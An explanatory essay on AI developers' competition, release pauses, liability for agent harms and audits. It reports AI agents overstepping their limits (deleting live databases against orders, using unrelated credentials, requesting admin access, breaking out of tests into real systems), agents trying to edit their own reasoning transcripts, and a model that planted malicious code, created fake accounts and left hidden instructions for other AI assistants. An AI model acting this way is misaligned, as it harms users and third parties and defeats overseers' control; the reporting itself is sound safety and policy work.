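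OpenAI also tested Astra itself. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes experts using it to attack a hardened web browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. To check whether Astra would misbehave unprompted, the company then set up very hard hacking tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

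OpenAI's pause is a counterexample to the payoff table because Anthropic was not pausing. Four days before OpenAI disclosed the training pause, Anthropic had reported that its most capable models did not require one if it followed the safeguards described in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI may have paused because the break-in had made another accident look much more expensive. If the expected cost of accidents in the table rises from $20 million to more than $50 million, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, gave another reason, saying that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

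The delay was also short. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) notes that Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI's warning, and that OpenAI said other paying customers would get it "over the coming days". OpenAI published its "critical" rating only two days before the release and promised the detailed test results for launch day. An outsider without special access could have done little to challenge the decision in that time. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

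Still, the delay does not seem to have made OpenAI less competitive. The company said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Some customers may have gone elsewhere during the delay, but OpenAI has not said how many. A developer that fears losing everything by waiting a few weeks could find this somewhat reassuring, though one successful delay does not show that the next would do as little harm to the business.

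### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It gave this version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, described that launch as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

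This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales to reduce a risk, but weaker evidence that competition does not matter. If Anthropic believed no rival would match Mythos for several months, it had little to lose by waiting. A restricted release can also bring in revenue and impress future customers. A harder test would be whether a developer held back an equally dangerous model when a rival was about to release one just as good.

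### What release dates can't show

The pace of releases in 2026 may reflect competition, but it could also have other causes. Google released four models in seven weeks, and OpenAI and Meta released consumer agents, called Dots and Muse. The companies may have been watching each other and hurrying, or they may have automated their tests or divided one large upgrade into several small ones. Release dates also depend on computing capacity, marketing plans and the government, which made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

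A release date shows when a safety check ended, but not when it began or what the developer left out. To tell whether competition shortened the check, an investigator would need to know how long the safety team asked for and how long it got. It would also help to know which planned tests the company dropped, whether anyone asked for a delay, and, if executives refused, whether they discussed a rival's launch. Companies rarely publish any of this, and when they explain a release date, they have reason to choose the most flattering explanation.

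An auditor with access to internal messages and test plans could collect this information without publishing commercial secrets. For example, auditors could report each year how many days of testing each developer's safety staff requested and how many they received. If the gap between the two grew whenever a rival was about to launch, the case for a rule that binds all developers would be much stronger. If it did not, supporters of voluntary checks would have evidence they now lack.

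The evidence so far suggests that competition affects how careful developers are willing to be. OpenAI and Anthropic both say so in their policies. Competition probably contributed to the shorter testing times of 2025. But a serious accident or a dangerous test result can make a developer delay a release even when its main rival does not.

### Asking to slow down together

Many employees of these companies think developers should slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control, and said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government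 to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace.

The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. According to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening it appeared, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was missing, which matters because a single large developer that refuses to slow down can put the others back in the prisoner's dilemma.

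Signing the statement required little, since it asks for the means to slow down later and does not ask anyone to slow down now. But the companies' leaders have gone somewhat further. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Soon after the statement appeared, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had discussed "the need to pace it" with the White House, and by late September he was describing OpenAI's decisions not to train some models as pacing.

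In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), some state lawmakers called on all the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for federal action. Outsiders would be able to verify that each company was complying. Verification would address the weakness in the repeated game, where a developer will wait only if it can tell that its rival is waiting too. The lawmakers did not intend the framework to replace government action.

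### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

American competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to delay their models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that a court could treat a promise to delay AI models as a restriction of output.

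The danger depends on how the developers arrange the delay. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a safety test:

| Arrangement | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable; a court might condemn it without weighing the benefits |
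| Each hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain; independent and objective tests would help to defend it |
| The law requires them to pause | None |

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic share an auditor, which finds that Google's new agent can copy itself to other computers and tells the other two companies to stop similar work until someone understands why. That might prevent two more dangerous releases. But a failed test at one company would then reduce what its rivals could sell, so a court might see the scheme as a way of restricting output.

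Courts applying competition law have good reason to be suspicious when AI developers agree to delay releases. Companies that agree to release fewer products can charge more for existing ones, and they might describe any convenient delay as a safety measure. In Tsoy's model of businesses that rent AI, a cartel also spends less on safety than competing firms do. An agreement to wait for a defined outside audit would be easier to defend than a general agreement to slow down, because a court could see what the delay was for and when it would end.

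Developers can already cooperate without delaying releases. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The September accord probably avoids most of the legal danger because it calls for companies to set standards and hire auditors but does not require them to delay a release.

Even a promise made by one company could create legal problems. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead thinks stopping alone would be lawful, but helping would require some agreement with the rival, which could turn the promise into an unlawful restriction. The charter also doesn't define which projects would qualify.

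Felstead suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation by extending existing laws on joint research and information sharing, or that regulators could publish guidance on what they would allow. Guidance would be quicker, but a federal agency's promise not to sue would not stop state attorneys general or private companies from bringing competition cases. A law requiring every developer to wait for an audit would avoid the problem, because developers obeying it would not be making an agreement with one another.

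## Who pays when an agent goes wrong?

In the example of the six-week check, the developer did not pay for damage to strangers, so that damage did not affect whether it waited. How carefully a company checks its agents therefore depends partly on how much of the harm it pays for, and critics think sellers of autonomous agents pay for very little of it.

### The risk-shifting argument

These critics argue that autonomy lets sellers cut costs while other people take on the extra risk. The argument has four premises:

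1. An agent that does not stop to ask for approval is cheaper to run and easier to sell.
2. The agent acts with the user's own accounts and permissions.
3. Its errors therefore harm the user or third parties.
4. The seller pays only a small part of the loss.

If all four are true, sellers will remove more approvals than they would if they had to pay for every accident.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a company deciding how many agents to run and how much to spend on checking their work. The decision depends partly on the "priced liability wedge", which is roughly the share of the harm from unchecked work that the company pays for. Suppose checking costs $30,000 a month and prevents $200,000 of expected harm. A company that pays for all the harm will check, but one that pays for 10% would save only $20,000 by checking, so it won't. Checking is worthwhile only if the company pays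 for at least 15% of the harm. In the paper's model, spending on checks falls to the lowest feasible level as that share approaches zero.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries about the same incentive. He asks why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AIs were cheaper and would "also absolve employers whenever they make a mistake". He wants the law to treat an AI agent like a human one, so that whoever deploys it is responsible for what it does.

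Both arguments are mainly about the company that deploys an agent, which is often a customer of the developer. If the law made a clinic's software supplier pay for all the harm its agent caused, the supplier would be careful. But the developer that trained the model might not be, because the loss would affect it only through its fees, as in Tsoy's model.

### What happens when users stop approving each step

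Since 14 August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have started in "auto mode" on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the agent's permission requests, but rejected 39% of the plans when the agent showed them a whole plan. People seem to think about a plan but approve a long series of commands without much thought.

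Many users had already removed approvals themselves. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This comparison was not an experiment, and the people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive. Still, some gain is plausible. Answering 100 requests a day at six seconds each would take an engineer only ten minutes, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users who must approve every command also can't start a large task and walk away. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once, but goes back to reviewing the agent's actions when its work affects other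 teams.

The first premise is therefore only partly right. Most of the saving goes to the user. Anthropic's cost per action probably rises a little, because the automated check uses computing power that Anthropic no longer charges these customers for. The company benefits because people like the product more and can leave it running for hours.

Removing human approvals also does not always make an agent more dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and partway through each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rates, an agent under the automated check would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous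 commands for the same number to get through.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic, which has an interest in these results, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

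Requiring approval for every command is evidently a weak safeguard, so replacing it with a good automated check may reduce the risk to everyone. The risk-shifting argument applies much better to a seller that removes approvals without replacing them.

### Acting with the user's accounts

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, since an agent that can't log in to an airline's site can't change a flight. People often overlook the difference between what an agent's permissions let it do and what its instructions allow. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) illustrates this with PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses.

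In April 2026, PocketOS was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a test system, the agent had a problem with a login credential. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete PocketOS's live database, which also erased the backups. This took about nine seconds. The agent broke written safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but the credential allowed the deletion and the cloud platform did not ask anyone to confirm it.

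Several companies could have prevented this. PocketOS could have kept the credential out of the agent's reach, the cloud platform could have required confirmation or stored the backups elsewhere, and Cursor or Anthropic could have made the agent less likely to improvise. Brinsa therefore thinks the term "developer" is too imprecise for deciding who is liable.

An agent can also try to give itself or others more access than the task needs. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

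*Delegation Rights* (2026) examines what happens when users, rather than the platforms that host their accounts, decide whether an agent may use them. In its model, user control encourages both users and agent companies to invest more, but it does not make the companies invest enough in safety. The benefit to society of a little more investment by the agent company is

∂V/∂i_A − K′(i_A),

where i_A is the investment, V is the value the agent produces and K is the expected harm. Because investment reduces harm, K′ is negative and the second part of the formula adds to the benefit. The company counts only a fraction of that part when it decides how much to invest. For example, suppose $1 million of safety work would prevent $3 million of harm. If the company counted a quarter of that, the work would be worth only $750,000 to it, and it would not do the work.

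The paper suggests protecting a user's right to delegate only when the agent's risk controls can be verified. This would give companies a commercial reason to accept an audit, because an agent that passed could use accounts that platforms might otherwise block it from using.

### Who the recent incidents harmed

Even when an agent never causes an accident, its users spend time and money checking its work before they rely on it, and more on correcting decisions based on errors they missed, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The same paper argues that when a new model makes cyberattacks easier, the cost falls mainly on the victims rather than on the developer or its users.

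Third parties are harder to protect because they never agreed to any terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies for a business. A bad order can affect the vendor, a rival firm, the manufacturer and, if the item is critical to safety, the workers who rely on it. The mistake may have several causes: a misleading web page, the software that retrieved it, the model that relied on it, the business that let the agent spend money, and a review process that let the mistake repeat. Unless someone kept a record of each step, a victim may be unable to prove who was responsible.

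The best-known incidents of the past year and a half harmed different groups of people:

| Incident | Who was harmed | Who bore the immediate cost | Was the agent in use by customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which alerted OpenAI | No, OpenAI was testing experimental models |
| Four break-ins by Claude models, disclosed July to September 2026 | Owners of outside computer systems | Those owners | No, the models were in cybersecurity tests |
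| False tip about unsolved murders, July 2026 | Philadelphia police | The police, who had to deal with the tip | No, though the model was already on sale |
| Deleted database, April 2026 | PocketOS and probably its car rental customers | PocketOS | Yes |
| Deleted database, July 2025 | The software community SaaStr | SaaStr, though the seller promised a refund | Yes |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

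In the four Anthropic cases, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation. But a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. A test by the UK AI Security Institute also led a Claude model to attack a real software project.

The Philadelphia case did less damage. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a police website, where it was marked as spam. The police objected mainly to the two months it took Anthropic to notice and report it. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions on real websites, including this tip and some actions on US government sites. The government's Super Intelligence Force called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent" and announced that all AI companies must report and fix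 such incidents immediately, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

The SaaStr loss looks more like what happened to PocketOS. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit and had told it to stop making changes. It still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, promised a refund and separated test databases from live ones.

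The third premise holds in all five cases, but not always for the reason critics give. Hugging Face, the police and the owners of the other systems were strangers, but the harm to them came from the developers' own tests, not from a product that a customer had bought. The losses from released products fell first on customers. A released agent could seriously harm strangers, but these cases offer little evidence of that.

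### What OpenAI's terms leave with the customer

OpenAI's terms cover both Dots and its coding agent, Codex. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, users of Dots and similar features are "responsible for actions they take". Users must also supervise the agent as closely as the task requires, monitor their accounts and promptly raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider.

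OpenAI's consumer *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, so a user whose agent deleted a database might get nothing for the data. For other losses, OpenAI will pay at most what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same limit from OpenAI's standard terms for businesses.

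Here is how that limit would work for three hypothetical customers, assuming that the whole loss counts as direct:

| Customer | Paid in the past 12 months | Loss | Most that OpenAI would owe | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer on a free plan | $0 | $2,000 | $100 | 5% |
| Subscriber paying $20 a month | $240 | $5,000 | $240 | 4.8% |
| Business on standard terms | $50,000 | $5 million | $50,000 | 1% |

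OpenAI's business terms also exclude all liability for beta services, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI counts alpha, preview and early-access features as beta services, so customers have the least protection when using its newest and least tested products.

Consumers must usually bring claims individually in arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can't join a class action. They can use a small claims court, but few people will go to that trouble to recover $240.

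Liability limits like these are common in software. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* counts similar limits on 287 of the 352 platforms it tracks. But an agent, unlike a word processor, can spend its owner's money or delete a company's records on its own, so the same clause leaves the buyer with much more risk.

The limit applies only as far as the law permits, and only to those who accepted OpenAI's terms. A hotel that never accepted them could sue OpenAI for the full amount it lost because of someone else's agent. However, a business that uses OpenAI's services under the consumer terms promises to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims connected with that use. If the hotel won a lawsuit against OpenAI over such a business's agent, OpenAI could try to recover the money from the business.

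### How some of the loss returns to the seller

Defenders of the industry can argue that users accept these terms because autonomy is worth the risk, which is a good argument when the user understands the risk and is the only person exposed to it. If an agent saves someone $50 a day and causes them $5 a day in expected losses, that person is better off even if the seller never pays for anything. But if the same agent also causes strangers $60 a day in expected losses, it does more harm than good, and the user still has a reason to keep it running because they gain $45 a day.

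Large customers can also negotiate their terms. OpenAI promises to defend many business customers against claims that its models' output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, provided they have not switched off the safety features. Its published service terms include no similar promise about an agent's actions. A large bank might get one, but a company the size of PocketOS probably could not.

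Payment companies may take on some of the risk to win customers' trust. Visa and OpenAI are building agents that can shop for people, and Schneier asks why anyone would trust them if Visa would not take responsibility for an unwanted purchase. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent their card had authorised whatever it bought.

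Courts have held some companies liable for what their AI systems told people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and made the airline compensate a passenger for a discount the chatbot had promised. Air Canada had deployed the chatbot, so the case does not establish that a developer would have to pay. In June 2026 a German court came closer to establishing that when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it adds to search results, because Google both develops and sells that system.

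An accident can also cost a developer money that never reaches the victim. For example, OpenAI's training pause and new monitoring did not compensate Hugging Face, but their cost gave OpenAI a strong reason to prevent another break-in.

The fourth premise is therefore mostly true of consumers and small businesses, who have little chance of recovering a large loss under the standard terms. It is less certain for large customers and for strangers. It may be wrong about accidents that make the news, since those can cost a developer far more than it would owe under any contract.

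### One model behind many services

The potential losses are much larger when an agent can access a system that many organisations share. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before that happened. A similar mistake at a cloud provider could interrupt thousands of businesses that didn't know the agent existed.

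Many agents may also run on the same model and share its faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, ten agents will fail. If the agents are unrelated, the failures will probably be spread over the year, and other hospitals can take the patients. If all the risk comes from one flaw in a shared model, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, perhaps on the same day. The average is still ten, but the second case is far more dangerous, and insurers try to avoid that kind of loss.

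The costs of a software failure can fall on the customer. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Delta Air Lines said it had lost about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million.

Governments have begun to advise operators of critical systems. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that control equipment such as pumps and power lines. It recommends keeping people responsible for safety decisions and ensuring that equipment can fail safely if the AI goes wrong. The advice is sensible but voluntary, and an operator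 that follows it fully can still depend on a supplier that does not.

### Negligence and foreseeability

A stranger harmed by an agent would probably sue for negligence. The victim would have to prove that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the harm.

Some American judges and scholars use a formula to decide what care is reasonable. Under this formula, a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose properly isolating a test network would cost $100,000 and prevent a 1% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so a company that skipped the precaution would be negligent.

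The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable company could have foreseen. As more incidents become public, it is getting harder for AI developers to argue that nobody could have predicted exactly what an agent would do. Jurors may not accept that argument at all. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document how they control risks.

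Audits could help either side in such a case. A developer that had acted on a good audit could use the audit to prove it took reasonable care. If the auditor had warned about the weakness that led to the accident, the victim could use the same report to prove the developer knew. This gives developers a reason to fix what auditors find, but it may also tempt some to avoid asking difficult questions.

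Hawthorne raises a more basic limit of negligence law in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties, a company can do everything the law requires and a victim can still have to bear the loss. Victims with purely financial losses may face a further problem, because American courts often reject negligence claims from people who suffered no injury or property damage. A shop that lost a day's sales because an agent took down a shared payment service might therefore get no compensation.

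Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness. Trout supports it for a narrow group of catastrophic accidents, with the amount capped and the developer alone responsible. Trout also sees a growing consensus among scholars that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users or operators can, which is a common reason for holding a party liable. Strict liability would make it harder for a developer to benefit from risks it imposed on others. But it would do little to deter a company too poor to pay, and it might discourage some useful products.

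Victims may also be able to sue a developer for a defective product. Or they might claim unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it earned unfairly at someone else's expense. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes both approaches but notes that courts have no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence. A public nuisance endangers or interferes with the community at large, so the state does not have to wait for each victim to sue.

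Foreseeability is still central to the case. California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, with their safeguards removed, in an environment they could escape from. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The unfair competition claim focuses on OpenAI's assurances that it tested models securely and watched them constantly, which Bonta says were misleading.

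Bonta also makes a version of the risk-shifting argument, saying that people and organisations that use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. It is not seeking damages for Hugging Face, so the state could win without Hugging Face recovering its losses.

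OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The other labs' incidents support his point, but they may not help OpenAI much in court, because a danger that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

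Public nuisance cases can be expensive for companies. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint. But that case took almost two decades, and a court may see an attack that lasted a few days as very different from paint that remained in people's homes.

In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company put speed to market ahead of users' safety. The case is about conversations with a chatbot, but it could help establish how much care an AI developer owes the people its products affect.

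### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating too. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi reports that the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that it plans to make top executives testify. It also intends to send demands to other AI organisations. Earlier reports named METR, an outside evaluator, as a subject of the inquiry, so evaluators may also have to answer for their part in an incident.

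The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, thinks existing law is enough for now and rejects the idea that a company can blame its agent. He said in September that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs of who gave an agent its task and what permissions and limits it had. Such logs would also help victims prove what caused their loss.

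Ferguson's comparison does not fit every case. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a database, and the company's written rules were supposed to prevent it. In 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law. An FTC case against a developer would therefore probably depend on what the developer knew about the danger and what it told the public.

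The FTC could also help enforce the September accord because, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, it can enforce public commitments of this kind. If a company told customers that an independent auditor was checking its controls when none was, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive.

Federal hacking laws may be less useful. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly suited to agents. An engineer who isolates a test badly may be careless but does not intend the agent to break into another company.

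The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it gets an order requiring the company to change. If the company breaks that order, the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but the money goes to the government rather than to the people the agent harmed.

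## Would a deep audit find the failures that matter?

Lawsuits and fines come after an accident. An audit can prevent the accident, but only if the auditor finds the fault first, and many of the faults people fear most are rare. Finding a very rare fault by giving an agent tasks and waiting for it to fail takes far more tests than auditors usually have time for.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

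An auditor can be 95% confident that an agent's true failure rate is below p after the agent completes about 3/p test tasks without failing. An agent that fails in a fraction p of its tasks has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n test tasks without failing, and that chance drops to 5% when n is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tasks needed | Running time at 30 minutes a task |
|---|---|---|
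| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1.5 million hours, or 171 years |

An auditor running 1,000 copies of the agent at once could finish the tasks in the last row in about nine weeks. At $2 of computing power per task, this would cost $6 million, while Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a whole AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. If the agent failed once, the auditor would need about 4,700 tasks instead of 3,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

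Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that averages one mistake in 1,000 steps completes a 1,000-step task without one only about 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it would need to average only one mistake in about 100,000 steps. Many mistakes do no harm because the agent notices and corrects them, but it cannot undo others, such as deleting a backup.

The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, but attackers deliberately make real tasks differ from the tests. Suppose one email wording in a million tricks an agent into paying a fake invoice. Random testing would almost never find that wording, but a criminal who found it could send it to every customer.

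Auditors therefore need evidence that covers many possible failures at once. They can confirm that an agent's login cannot delete a database by reading the permission settings, without running any tasks. Records of past work also help, because they can cover more tasks than any outside tester could stage. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The review found the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

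But software has to read most of those records, and it can miss things. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators used on the records from the Hugging Face break-in "super, super unreliable". Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents had also tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. An auditor who relies on records therefore has to check who could have edited them, including the agents themselves.

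### Too little time and computing power

Some evaluators said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators now often get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap. Suppose four testers share a cap of 60 tasks an hour. In five days of continuous testing, each could run 1,800 tasks, which is too few to rule out even a 1-in-1,000 failure.

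Good tests are also getting more expensive. Leading models score so highly on many existing cybersecurity tests that the tests no longer distinguish them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test built from serious, unpublished flaws. Canal's team would have to buy them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

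Some evaluators are not limited mainly by money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. To assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, about six full-time staff could answer the same question at five developers twice a year. That is affordable, but a deep audit would cover dozens of questions.

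Access is harder to buy. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on developers' "good side" because companies let them in voluntarily. Chan thinks this is why testing periods are short and access is restricted. A law that guaranteed access would fix much of this problem, even if the auditor couldn't delay a release.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

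In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the real internet during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given the agents two hacking challenges, with live internet access and some safety filters off. The unsanctioned action occurred in 19 of 122 attempts, according to the technical report Willison quotes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

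In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). As far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed.

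Although the failure occurred in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), a tester with time for only ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of never seeing it.

### What AISI changed in the replays

On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had attacked. The researchers replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its working history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited that summary to add as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately,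 they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four of the edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 in place, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions rather than in a summary, where the model might treat it as less binding.

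Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Still, an auditor who interviews a model about its rules learns little about whether it will follow them during a long task.

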